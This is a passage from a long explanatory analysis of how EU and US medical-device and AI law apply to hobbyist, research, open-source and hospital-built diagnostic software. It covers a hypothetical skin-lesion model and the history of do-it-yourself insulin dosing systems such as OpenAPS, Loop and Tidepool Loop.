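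The requirement of a link to interstate commerce is unlikely to exempt the programmer, because downloads routinely cross state lines and courts presume the link when the government brings a case about a device. If the model stays on the programmer's own computer, however, they have not distributed it or introduced it into commerce, so neither the notification rule nor the prohibition applies.

### The lesion model in six situations

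The table assumes that the model counts as a medical device, that in Europe it belongs to a class that needs a notified body, and that the AI Act's high-risk duties have begun to apply.

| Situation | EU: MDR | EU: AI Act | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The programmer checks their own moles | Almost certainly does not apply | **Unsettled** whether the programmer is a provider, but few duties either way | No authorisation needed |
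| A friend uses a copy | Probably does not apply to an occasional gift | Probably does not apply | No 510(k) needed; **unsettled** whether the general prohibition applies |
| Free app-store release with no income | **Unsettled**: depends on whether the release is commercial | **Unsettled** for the same reason | **Unsettled** whether this is commercial distribution; the general prohibition can apply |
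| Free release that earns money from advertising | Very probably applies | Very probably applies, as high-risk | Probably needs authorisation |
| A family doctor uses a free copy on patients | **Unsettled** for a one-off gift; applies to commercial supply | The doctor is a deployer and the programmer probably a provider; **unsettled** whether the model is high-risk | **Unsettled**: a model made for one doctor may not need a 510(k) |
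| Sale to the public | Applies | Applies, as high-risk | Needs authorisation |

Under the AI Act, a non-commercial gift to a friend does not count as placing on the market. It does not count as putting into service either, because that term covers supply to a deployer or for the supplier's own use, and a friend who checks their own moles is not a deployer. In the United States, the gift could breach the general prohibition if the copy crossed a state line, although the FDA would have little reason to pursue it. The friend could still sue if the model missed a melanoma.

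A free app-store release is the hardest case in Europe. A regulator would point out that the listing is permanent, that anyone can download the app and that people rely on it for a serious decision. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list a first release through an app store as a way of placing such a model on the market. The programmer would answer that the definition still requires a commercial activity, and that a person with no income, company or plans for either is not conducting one. The regulator probably has the better case, because the Blue Guide's allowance for hobbyists covers only occasional supply, and a permanent listing is hard to call occasional. But the allowance seems to have been written for physical goods, which a hobbyist has to keep making in order to supply more people, whereas a single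 upload can supply a million.

If the app displays paid adverts, the programmer earns a regular income from it, which makes the supply look like a business even though users pay nothing. In the United States, the programmer could still argue that nobody had offered the app for sale, but a court might well regard a product that earns money from each user as commercial. If the programmer pays to promote the app, the promotion is evidence of both a business purpose and a medical one.

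A doctor's use is professional, so the AI Act's personal exception does not apply. Supplying a system directly to a deployer, such as this doctor, for first use counts as putting it into service, even outside a commercial activity. Giving the model to a doctor can therefore make the programmer a provider when giving it to a friend would not. Whether the model is high-risk again depends on the MDR. If the MDR covers only commercial supply, a one-off gift does not need a notified body's assessment, and the high-risk duties do not apply. If "made available to the final user" has its ordinary meaning, handing the model to the doctor is enough to bring it under the MDR.

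In the United States, licensed practitioners who make or alter devices solely for use in their own practice do not have to register, according to GPO's *21 CFR § 807.65* (2012). This would cover a doctor who wrote the model, but not a programmer who wrote it for a doctor. The programmer might instead rely on the exemption in Chan Robles' *21 C.F.R. § 807.85 Exemption from premarket notification*, which covers a device that is intended solely for one doctor, is not generally available to others and is not advertised. The programmer would lose that exemption by putting the model in an app store.

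Neither exemption gives a doctor complete freedom. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Michael Kaplan, a Nevada urologist who had reused single-use needle guides in prostate biopsies. The court held that a doctor can hold a device "for sale" by using it on patients, even if the patient doesn't take it home. A doctor who used an unauthorised lesion model in a paid consultation could face the same argument.

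Sale to the public is the clearest case of commercial supply in both systems, but they could treat a single private sale differently. If the programmer sold one copy to a neighbour for €5, European authorities might regard it as occasional supply by a hobbyist. In the United States, offering that copy for sale would fit the definition of commercial distribution.

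## Research projects and freely published code

A programmer who never sells the lesion model may still want a hospital to test it or other people to build on it. European law has exemptions for research and for open-source software, and American law has a procedure for testing unauthorised devices on patients. None of these provisions allows someone to release an unreviewed diagnostic tool to the public just by calling it an experiment.

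### The AI Act's two research exemptions

Article 2(6) of the AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The exemption covers finished tools, so a university could build a program that sorts images of tumours and use it in its studies for years without having any obligations under the Act, as long as nobody used it to diagnose a patient.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before anyone places the system on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers this work even if it is entirely commercial, so a company training a lesion app to sell need not comply with the Act until launch. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The July 2026 amendments left both provisions unchanged, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital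 Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

The programmer's work at home easily fits Article 2(8). Article 2(6) is harder to satisfy because both the development and the use must be for research. Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026), in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions*, describe a hospital system for detecting melanoma whose developers abandon plans to use it on patients and finish it purely for research. They consider it unclear whether the system is exempt, since it began as a clinical tool, although it is now no more dangerous than one always meant for research.

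According to Meszaros and colleagues, a university that buys a commercial lung cancer program and uses it only for studies cannot rely on Article 2(6). They base this on Recital 25, a passage in the Act's non-binding preamble, which keeps any other system used for research within the Act, as the text on the AI Act Explorer website confirms. The European drug industry's federation reads the exemption more broadly and argues that it covers AI used solely for research and development of medicines, the law firm Pinsent Masons reports. That is plausible for a program a drug company builds for its own laboratory, but the word "developed" makes it harder to argue for one the company buys off the shelf.

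### Why the exemptions fit research badly

Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to publish their code and models so that others can check the results. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that researchers who do so can lose their exemption from the Act. Article 2(6) refers only to putting a system into service, so in their view it does not cover placing one on the market, which can include offering it as a free download. The exemption in Article 2(8) also ends once a system is placed on the market. A researcher who uploads a high-risk system could then have to meet the same risk management and documentation requirements as a company.

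Wernick and Meding consider several objections, including that EU law protects the freedom of science and that academic publishing is not a commercial activity. They answer that legislators chose to protect science through specific exemptions, whose limits must be respected, and that "commercial" is broad enough to cover professional work. The second answer is weaker because they support it with the exception for people who use AI in a non-professional capacity. That exception concerns users, while the definition of market supply concerns suppliers. A university that posts a model beside a paper, with no product or customer in mind, has a good argument that it is not supplying anything commercially, though a technology company's research laboratory would find that harder to argue.

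Many university projects also have commercial partners, and Meszaros and colleagues point out that some funders require one even for work with no obvious application. The Act leaves unclear whether a model built purely for science retroactively loses its exemption if it later proves valuable. A company can also exploit this vagueness to delay the cost of compliance by describing its product as research.

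One hypothetical evasion they list involves a Belgian company that trains a model at home and hires an Indian firm to test it on patients in India. They think such schemes are unlikely to succeed because the Act covers systems that affect people in the EU. This reasoning works well if a Belgian hospital receives results from a server abroad, but it offers little protection to the patients in India, who would have to rely on Indian law.

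Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the Act or issue an authoritative interpretation confirming that researchers may publish. Researchers could label their models "pre-compliant research publications", and safeguards would stop companies from launching products this way. Meszaros and colleagues ask for clearer definitions of scientific research and real-world conditions, and a way to decide when a system has moved from research into use. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, call for detailed guidelines and for safe harbours that exempt anyone who meets set conditions. They warn that the research provisions in data-protection law were also meant to help scientists but often left small institutions with more paperwork.

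A safe harbour would remove most of the doubt for someone who publishes a model with a paper. A safe harbour for hospital tests would be harder to write, because two tests with the same written description can affect patients differently. The Commission plans to prioritise guidance on both exemptions, especially for medicines and devices, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

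### Testing an unauthorised device on patients

Device law has its own rules for experiments on people. In the United States, an investigational device exemption (IDE) lets the person or body responsible for a study, called the sponsor, supply a device that the FDA has not authorised. The permission the sponsor needs depends on whether the device poses a "significant risk". Significant-risk devices include those that are substantially important in diagnosing disease and could seriously endanger a participant's health.

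For a significant-risk device, the sponsor must apply to the FDA and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. An institutional review board (an ethics committee) must also approve the study. For other devices, the sponsor needs approval only from the board, but must still obtain participants' consent, monitor the study and keep records. The sponsor first judges the risk, but the board can disagree, and the FDA makes the final decision.

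The risk depends on how the study uses the device. If dermatologists relied on the lesion model to decide which moles to biopsy, a wrong "not suspicious" result could leave a melanoma in place, which is a strong reason to treat the study as significant-risk. If they biopsied every lesion whatever the model's answer, as the doctors did in DermaSensor's main study, the same mistake would do little harm. The rules exempt some diagnostic studies from nearly all IDE requirements if the test is non-invasive and puts no energy into the body, and if nobody relies on a result without confirming it by an established method. A study of the lesion model that biopsied every lesion might qualify.

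Sponsors may not promote an investigational device, claim that it is safe or effective, or charge more than they need to recover their costs. An app is not investigational in this sense if its programmer calls it "experimental" but offers it to everyone in an app store with no study plan or ethics review.

The European equivalent is a clinical investigation under the MDR. The sponsor applies to the member state, an ethics committee reviews the plan, and participants give informed consent. For a Class III device, the national authority must authorise the study. For Class I devices and non-invasive devices in Classes IIa and IIb, the sponsor can usually start once the authority has accepted the application as complete, unless the ethics committee has rejected the study. The dispute over the lesion app's class therefore matters before sale, because the company could not test a Class III app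 until the authority authorised the study.

The July 2026 amendments opened the AI Act's separate procedure for real-world testing to medical devices. The legislators' stated reason was to foster innovation, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. Under the amended text in the AI Act Explorer's *Article 60*, the provider sends a testing plan to the national authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test may last six months and may be extended for another six. The MDR's rules still apply, so the sponsor of a lesion study may have to satisfy both.

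### Running the model silently

A hospital may first try a model in silent mode, where it analyses current patients' data but staff do not see its output. Meszaros and colleagues think this may already count as real-world testing, because the Act defines such testing as a trial of the system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, whether or not a doctor reads the output. If the hospital is only checking that photographs reach the server intact, the work might still count as development. The Act never defines "real-world conditions", so the boundary between development and real-world testing is unclear.

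| How the hospital runs the lesion model | AI Act | Device law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On stored photographs, in a laboratory | Exempt as development | Usually not a clinical investigation in the EU; ethics review, but seldom an FDA application, in the US |
| On current patients, with the answers hidden | **Unsettled**: may be real-world testing | EU rules on clinical investigations may apply; probably exempt from most IDE rules in the US |
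| On current patients, with the answers shown to doctors in a study | Real-world testing | Clinical investigation in the EU; IDE rules in the US |
| In routine care | Put into service | Rules for devices in use, including any for in-house devices |

The hospital could use the same photographs in the first two rows. If it waited three months and then ran the model on the stored photographs in a laboratory, it could measure the model's accuracy with much less legal doubt. It would not learn whether the system keeps working on a busy afternoon when the network is slow, which is one reason to run a silent trial. Data-protection law applies to identifiable photographs in every row.

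A silent trial can also begin to affect patients' care. Suppose the model flags a mole that a dermatologist has just judged harmless. If the researchers tell the clinic, the model has affected the patient's care, but if they don't, a melanoma may go on growing. They could plan for this by having a second dermatologist promptly review every photograph on which the model and the first doctor disagree. The model's output would then determine who gets a second opinion, so the ethics committee should assess the study as one that changes care.

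### What the open-source exemption leaves out

Under Article 2(12), the AI Act does not apply to systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone use, study, change and share the software. The exemption does not apply if someone places the system on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or if the system falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency rules. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a note by the law firm Orrick, calls the exemption "surprisingly limited".

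A lesion app that needs a notified body and that a company places on the market is high-risk under the AI Act, whatever its licence. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, nevertheless states that the Act "does not impose any requirements on open source AI systems". That is roughly right for an open-source program that sorts photographs but wrong for the lesion app. The mistake will have few consequences before August 2028, when the high-risk duties start to apply to devices. But the company already needs a certificate under the MDR, which has no open-source exemption, as the Johner Institute itself explains.

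The exemption in Article 2(12) adds very little for diagnostic software. A programmer who publishes code outside any commercial activity has not placed it on the market anyway, and one who publishes a high-risk system commercially loses the exemption.

Researchers can also lose the open-source exemption by restricting how others use their model. Wernick and Meding advise researchers who want to reduce the risk of becoming providers to publish only the model, because the high-risk duties attach to complete systems. They also advise allowing its use only for research. However, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models do not accept a research-only licence as open source, according to Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. The lesion model is not a general-purpose model, but regulators may well read "open-source" the same way in Article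 2(12). The researcher would still lose little by following the advice, since the exemption protects so few medical systems.

### When published code is a device

Under device law, the purpose of published code matters, as well as whether it is supplied commercially. The Johner Institute says that developers can avoid device status by limiting the purpose to research, training or the development of other devices, and that it helps to state that the software is not for diagnosis. How convincing such a statement is depends on what the programmer releases with it.

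The programmer of a mole-checking model might publish only the training code, alongside a paper. Users would have to collect photographs and train a model before they could check a mole, so the code is closer to a description of a method than to a product. The trained weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, are easier to use because someone with modest programming skills could load them and score a photograph the same day. If the page accompanying the weights reports test results and sets no threshold for "suspicious", the page is still clearly written for researchers.

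A public web page that labels uploaded photographs takes no skill to use. Wernick and Meding note that adding a user interface turns a model into a system under the AI Act, so a demonstration meant only to illustrate a paper could bring duties that publishing the weights alone would not. A phone app that tells people to photograph a mole in daylight and see a doctor if the result is red is a finished product for patients.

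A "research only" notice is therefore believable on the weights but hardly believable on the app. A README file, the introductory page of a code repository, is part of the product's instructions, so it counts against the notice if it explains how to check one's own moles. In 2013, the FDA took the position, in guidance on laboratory tests labelled for research use only, that the label does not protect a company whose other conduct shows that it intends the test for diagnosis. If the programmer answered strangers' emails about what their scores meant, those replies could be similar evidence.

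American publishers can also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The FDA would therefore probably struggle to stop someone from publishing training code with a paper. This argument helps much less with the phone app, because the agency would be regulating what the app does for patients, not the ideas in its code.

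### Who pays when the code is wrong

A patient whose melanoma the model missed may sue whether or not a regulator acts. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for death or injury caused by a defective product even if they were not careless. The patient has to prove the defect, the injury and the link between them. But if the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, a court must presume a defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A company that sold the lesion app without meeting the MDR's requirements could therefore have to prove that the app was not defective.

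A manufacturer can also be liable for faulty updates and missing security updates while it controls the software, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian guide for small businesses. Januschewsky argues that the directive matters more than the AI Act to small firms that build their own software. That may well be true for the lesion app's company, since damages for a single death could exceed its maximum fine of €60,000 under the AI Act.

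The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the older rules still govern earlier products. Member states must write it into national law by that date. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until a state writes the directive into its law, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company.

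The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the programmer posts the lesion model with no business purpose and a company builds it into a paid app that misses a melanoma, the company is liable for the defect even though it did not write the faulty code. The programmer is not liable under the directive. The same principle applies to AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries the agent causes.

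The company is also the manufacturer under the MDR and the provider under the AI Act. It cannot expect much help from the programmer. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires most suppliers of components for high-risk systems to give the provider information and technical assistance, but Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this requirement among those with an open-source exemption. The company would have to find out for itself which photographs the model was trained on and how the diagnoses were confirmed. If the programmer kept no records, it might have to train a new model.

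If the company instead pays the programmer for a customised version, the supply is commercial, and the programmer can be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component, together with the company. Under the directive's preamble, taking personal data instead of money can also make a supply commercial, unless the developer uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility. The directive would probably cover a free, open-source app that collected users' photographs to train a later paid version.

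Where the directive does not apply, a patient can still sue the programmer for negligence under national law. The patient might argue that it was careless to publish an app for checking moles without testing it on dark skin. Open-source licences usually disclaim all liability, but a patient whose doctor downloaded the code never agreed to the licence, and many countries limit how far people can exclude liability for injuries they carelessly cause. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to bring in AI cases, then withdrew it. Members of the European Parliament were divided in October over whether to revive such rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

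In the United States, liability depends mainly on state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, so a patient may have to prove negligence. Great Britain still uses a 1987 statute that does not clearly cover downloaded software. The Johner Institute expects the risk of a lawsuit to grow with the defendant's wealth and the product's economic importance, which makes a hobbyist much less likely to be sued than a company that has built a successful app on the hobbyist's code.

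## Patients who build their own insulin dosing systems

Insulin dosing is the best-documented case of hobbyists automating medical treatment. Since 2014, people with type 1 diabetes and their families have written software that decides how much insulin to give, and others have used the published code to build the same systems. A mistake by one of these systems can leave its user unconscious within hours. When 48 experts published guidance for clinicians, the German science news service idw reported more than 10,000 users worldwide.

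### How the loop works

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that moves glucose from the blood into the body's cells. Too little insulin lets acids build up in the blood, too much can make glucose fall until the person passes out, and either can be fatal. *Prescribing unapproved medical devices?* (Roberts, Moore and Quigley, 2021) explains that the right dose is hard to judge because it changes with meals, exercise and illness. Many patients wear a sensor under the skin that measures glucose continuously and a pump that delivers insulin through a small tube. Unless something connects the two devices, patients have to read the sensor, work out the dose and set the pump themselves, even at night.

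In an automated system, a sensor takes a glucose reading every few minutes, an algorithm predicts where glucose is heading, and a pump gives more or less insulin in response. One widely used program, Loop, makes its prediction by adding up the expected effects of food and insulin, then adjusting for the recent glucose trend and for errors in its earlier predictions, according to *A European regulatory pathway for Tidepool loop* (Downey, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2023).

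Suppose a user's glucose is 180 milligrams per decilitre and their target is 110. They have told the program that one unit of insulin lowers their glucose by 50 and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. They still have 20 grams of carbohydrate to absorb, which will raise glucose by 100, and 1.5 units of insulin still working, which will lower it by 75. Leaving out its two other adjustments, the program predicts 205. That is 95 above the target, so the user needs about 1.9 more units. The program repeats the calculation with the next reading and can reduce or stop the insulin if glucose falls faster than expected. Users generally still have to enter their meals.

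These systems mostly use rule-based control algorithms written by people, not models trained on data. They are still relevant to regulating AI because device law is based mainly on what software is for and how much harm it could do. If somebody replaced Loop's formula with a neural network, the same legal questions would apply about who built the system and who received it. The safety record is harder to apply to AI, because a user can check the dose above by hand but could not do that with a trained model.

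### Code without a finished product

Dana Lewis, who has type 1 diabetes, and Scott Leibrand built the first of these systems from an older insulin pump in December 2014, according to AJMC's *FDA Issues Warning on Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas*. They released the code the following year as OpenAPS. Loop does a similar job on an iPhone, and AndroidAPS on an Android phone. Users adopted the slogan "We are not waiting". Some disliked the commercial products, while others could not get an insurer to pay for the one they wanted. In Britain in 2021, patients without public funding had to pay roughly £2,600 to £3,700 for the equipment, plus supplies, according to Roberts and colleagues.

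The three projects provide source code, not working devices. Volunteers publish the code on the code-sharing site GitHub, write guides, answer questions online and sometimes hold meetings where people build their systems together. Each user has to turn the code into an app that a phone can run, install it, connect their own pump and sensor, and enter their own settings. This takes some technical skill, although AI tools that write software are making such work easier.

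This arrangement matters legally because patients make the finished device themselves and use it on their own bodies. The volunteers give away instructions and unfinished software, so in Europe they have a good argument that they are not supplying a device in the course of a commercial activity. In the United States, AJMC reported in 2019 that the FDA had left the developers alone because they sold nothing and gave the software away. That practice protects developers less than a legal exemption would, because the statute bans distributing misbranded or adulterated devices even when they are free.

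The volunteers' legal defence is also weaker in one respect than that of a researcher who publishes a lesion model. The researcher can say that the code is for study, but the guides to these systems explain how to dose a person with insulin, so their medical purpose is obvious. The volunteers' defence depends heavily on leaving some steps to the user, and a volunteer who posted a ready-to-install app would lose most of it.

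The pumps and sensors are usually authorised products, but users connect them in ways the manufacturers did not intend, which invalidates the warranty. *Open source automated insulin delivery* (Oliver, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) reports that some systems also relied on old pumps that manufacturers no longer supported and that had known security weaknesses.

### From users' own figures to a randomised trial

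In 2016 and 2018, users published reports of better sleep and more time with their glucose in the recommended range. Oliver and colleagues objected that these reports lacked measurements from before people started using the systems and came from a self-selected group. People able to build such a system are probably also unusually careful about their diabetes. Those who tried one and gave up may never have reported anything, and the database of readings donated by OpenAPS users covered only the times when the system was running.

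*A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a small Polish study of 12 people who switched to AndroidAPS. The share of time their glucose was in the target range rose from 68 to 79 per cent in 12 weeks. But their glucose control was already good at the start, with an HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over several months, of 6.8 per cent. A British study in the same review compared 30 people using home-built systems with 38 using a commercial one, Medtronic's 670G. HbA1c fell by 0.9 percentage points in the first group and 0.1 in the second. The study did not assign patients at random, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of person who builds a system.

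The CREATE trial in New Zealand dealt with this problem by randomly assigning people to a system. *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes* (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 48 children and 49 adults. Forty-four of them used a modified version of AndroidAPS with the OpenAPS algorithm, and the other 53 used a pump and a sensor with no automatic link between them. Few were enthusiasts, since according to The Hospitalist only 6 per cent of the children and 18 per cent of the adults had used an automated system before.

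| After 24 weeks | Open-source system | Pump and sensor only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time in target range at the start | 61.2% | 57.7% |
| Time in target range at the end | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| People in range more than 70% of the time | 60% | 15% |
| Severe low glucose or ketoacidosis | None | None |

After adjustment, time in range was 14 percentage points higher in the open-source group (95 per cent confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about three hours and twenty minutes more a day. The benefit did not differ significantly between children and adults. Two people left the open-source group because of connection problems.

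This is strong evidence that the algorithm controls glucose better than patients do by hand, and it comes from a more demanding test than most authorised AI devices have undergone. The evidence on safety is weaker. If none of 44 people has a severe episode in 24 weeks, the true risk over that period could still be as high as about 7 per cent. The trial also tested only one version of the software with one model of pump, and the researchers set the glucose targets. Diana Isaacs, a diabetes pharmacist at the Cleveland Clinic, told The Hospitalist that the trial was not "a true mirror of the real world", where users choose their own settings. The trial also did not compare the open-source system with a commercial automated one, although many patients can now choose between the two.

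### The overdose and the FDA's warning

On 17 May 2019, the FDA issued its first warning about home-built systems, after receiving a report of a patient who survived an insulin overdose but needed medical attention. The patient's glucose sensor was authorised, but a separate, unauthorised product was converting its signal into glucose values. *Patient Use of Unapproved Diabetes Management Devices Poses Insulin Dosing Risks* (Mulero, 2019) reports that this product repeatedly sent false high readings to an automated dosing system, which was also unauthorised and gave too much insulin. It was unclear whether the false readings alone caused the overdose or whether the dosing software had also malfunctioned.

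In its announcement, the FDA accused unnamed manufacturers of illegally marketing unauthorised devices and components. It was milder with patients, acknowledging that some built their own systems out of preference or because of cost. It worried that they might not fully understand the risks and advised them to use only products it had reviewed. It also pointed out that combining devices creates new risks, even if each works well separately. In this case, a glucose measurement error led to the wrong treatment, with no person checking in between.

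The developers of OpenAPS, Loop and AndroidAPS replied jointly that the incident had happened outside the United States and that the patient had recovered. They asked users to report any harm. According to Mulero, the OpenAPS developers added that the notice concerned one patient using an unspecified version of their algorithm, and that they had tried without success to learn more. They called for "radical transparency".

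The developers were right that a single report cannot show how often these systems cause harm, but they could not supply a rate either. Oliver and colleagues were certain that some users had suffered severe low glucose, and found no system for recording such events. Users can report to the FDA, but a volunteer project has no manufacturer with a duty to collect complaints, investigate them and warn other users. As a result, the developers had difficulty finding out which version the patient had used. A company that had sold the system would normally have had records to start from.

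### Building for oneself, for a friend or for a child

The German Diabetes Association commissioned a legal opinion on these systems, published in July 2018. According to Oliver and colleagues' summary, building a system for oneself is not a criminal offence, but the user cannot hold the makers of the pump and sensor liable, because the user has departed from the devices' intended purpose. Someone who builds a system and passes it to another patient, even if it is identical to their own, could face prosecution under Germany's Medical Devices Act and product liability.

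Germany has since replaced that act. Under the old act, handing a device to somebody else counted as placing it on the market whether or not money changed hands, while the MDR also requires a commercial activity. A one-off gift to a friend may therefore no longer break the rules on market supply. The giver could still be prosecuted under general criminal law if the friend died because the giver built the system carelessly.

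Parents who build a system for a child fit neither German category neatly. If the categories are read literally, the parents have made a device and passed it to another person, but it stays within the family and they continue to run it. Nobody would ordinarily call that commercial. Dickson, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *#WeAreNotWaiting DIY artificial pancreas systems and challenges for the law*, include parents among those whose possible liability in Britain is uncertain if something goes wrong. Roberts and colleagues leave children out of their defence of prescribing these systems, because a doctor treating a child must put the child's best interests first.

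CREATE gives parents some support on that point, since nearly half its participants were aged 7 to 15. But it is harder to argue that a home-built system is in the child's interests when the family can get an authorised automated system suitable for the child's age. The argument is stronger for a child who is too young for the authorised products or whose insurer will not pay, although CREATE did not include children under seven.

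### Doctors and nurses who support users

According to the German opinion, clinicians need not refer anyone to an open-source system, but if a patient asks about one or already uses it, they must explain the risks and record that they did. If they train patients to use such a system, they may take on legal duties as its operator. Even introducing a patient to an experienced user could lead to prosecution for placing an uncertified device on the market.

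British lawyers have been much more reassuring. In 2021 Roberts and colleagues argued that guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, does not stop doctors from discussing or prescribing these systems and might sometimes require a discussion. In a 2026 book chapter, summarised in the University of Birmingham's *Can Clinicians Be Held Liable for Caring for OS AID Users?*, Victoria Moore and Muireann Quigley think a court is highly unlikely to find a clinician negligent.

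A patient who sues must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, failed to meet the proper standard and caused the harm. Clinicians meet the standard if a responsible body of their colleagues would accept what they did and that view withstands logical scrutiny. A doctor who never mentions open-source systems probably meets this standard, since no regulator has approved them. A doctor who describes them accurately and says that they are unapproved probably does too. The main legal risk is that a doctor gives careless advice about technical details and the patient relies on it and comes to harm.

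Doctors who prescribe a licensed pump and sensor in line with national guidelines are also unlikely to be liable. The patient then decides to install the software, configures it and runs it every day, and a court would probably treat those decisions as breaking the link between the prescription and the injury. This argument is convincing for a doctor who only writes the prescription, but it would be weaker for one who chose the settings with the patient, because the patient's decisions would be less independent. A court could also reduce the patient's damages for their share of the blame.

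The two countries differ partly because the lawyers considered different questions. The German opinion covered criminal and device law as well as civil liability, while the British chapter deals only with negligence claims. The evidence had also improved by 2026. *Open-source automated insulin delivery*, an international consensus statement by Braune, Lal and colleagues, had given health professionals practical guidance. The statement makes it easier for a British doctor to show that responsible colleagues accept the practice.

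### Turning community code into a cleared device

Howard Look, whose daughter was diagnosed with type 1 diabetes in 2011, founded the non-profit Tidepool two years later. In 2018 Tidepool set out to make an authorised version of Loop for people who could not build their own. It applied to the FDA in December 2020 and obtained clearance in January 2023, according to the Digital Medicine Society's case study *Tidepool's Regulatory Journey*. Look told T1D Exchange, a diabetes organisation, that the pandemic had been a bad time to apply because FDA staff were dealing with hundreds of Covid tests.

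Tidepool Loop went through 510(k), with Control-IQ, a dosing algorithm from the pump maker Tandem, as its predicate. The FDA had authorised Control-IQ through De Novo in 2019. The special controls for that type of device required clinical evidence, which 510(k) applicants do not always need.

Tidepool obtained that evidence from the unauthorised version. In an observational study, an independent research centre followed adults and children who started using Loop with the community's guides. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* reports that their time in the target range rose by an average of 1.6 hours a day, to 73 per cent. The study had no randomised comparison group, so it was weaker evidence of benefit than CREATE, but it let the FDA see how the algorithm behaved when people had set it up themselves.

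The rest of the work was less visible to patients. Tidepool brought the community's code into its quality management system, and it describes hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests, along with simulations and risk assessments. It also had to satisfy the FDA on cybersecurity. It agreed on steps for adding new pumps and sensors without another application, much like a predetermined change control plan. Anyone may still copy and alter the code of Tidepool Loop, but the clearance does not cover their version. Tidepool itself needs a new clearance for significant changes to the algorithm.

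Patients could not get the app immediately after clearance, because the FDA reviews the algorithm, sensor and pump separately and clears each pump to work only with named partners. Downey and colleagues found that in late 2023 no pump on sale was cleared to work with Tidepool Loop. Deka, an engineering company, solved this by combining its own pump with the Loop algorithm in a product called twiist. The FDA cleared twiist in 2024, and it went on sale across the United States after a limited launch, according to HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide*.

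Tidepool now offers Tidepool Loop only through companies that license it, most recently Sequel Med Tech, which sells twiist. In October 2026 the FDA extended twiist's clearance to adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. In a 13-week trial of 307 such adults, time in range rose from 57 to 73 per cent and nobody had severe low glucose, according to Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*. An algorithm that began as a community project has reached patients who would never have built it, though Tidepool's original plan for an app that works with a pump of the user's choice is still some way off. Some users of the community versions may prefer to keep them, because authorised systems limit how low users can set their glucose target.

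### Why Europe was harder

Downey and colleagues examined in 2023 how Tidepool Loop would fare on the other side of the Atlantic:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely class | II | III | IIb |
| Clinical evidence | Required for this type of device | Required | Required |
| Relying on a competitor's device | Possible without the competitor's agreement | Needs a contract giving access to its full technical file | Possible without a contract |

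The European class is higher because a wrong dose of insulin can kill. For a small non-profit, the contract may be a bigger obstacle than the class. Tidepool could name Tandem's product as its predicate in the United States without asking Tandem, but in the EU it would need a contract giving it access to a rival's technical file. Without one, it would have to rely on clinical data about its own product, and the American study should count towards that.

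In the EU, Tidepool would also lack some of the help it had from the FDA. The EU has no special controls for dosing algorithms, and Downey and colleagues thought it might be hard to agree in advance on how to add new pumps. Two commercial dosing algorithms, CamAPS FX and Diabeloop's, reached the European market as Class IIb devices, but they were certified under the older, less demanding directives. Downey and colleagues expect both to move up to Class III when their transitional period ends, and warn that differences between the three regulatory systems could discourage open-source developers from seeking authorisation.

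## Hospitals that build their own AI

Unlike people who build their own insulin systems and take the risk themselves, a hospital that builds its own software places the risk on patients, who may not know that the software exists. But rules written for commercial supply fit the hospital badly because it doesn't sell a product.

Hospitals have good reasons to build their own AI. They already hold the records needed to train a model, and their doctors can shape the result. According to DHInsights, Stanford Medicine spent two years developing ChatEHR, which lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record, and tested it with a small group before a wider release. A hospital can also put its tool inside the record system. Gottlieb cites a study in which ChatGPT reasoned better than doctors, but doctors who could consult it did not make significantly better decisions. He attributes this partly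 to the chatbot being in a separate portal.

Some of these tools are not medical devices, because they only handle administration or meet the four criteria for decision support. The harder cases are models that are clearly devices, such as the lesion model in a hospital's dermatology department.

### Why American hospitals think they are exempt

Many academic medical centres, the hospitals attached to medical schools, are building their own AI. Gary Weissman, a senior fellow at Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute, told the institute that most of these hospitals consider such AI exempt from FDA oversight. The hospitals argue that they do not distribute the software commercially and that using it is part of practising medicine.

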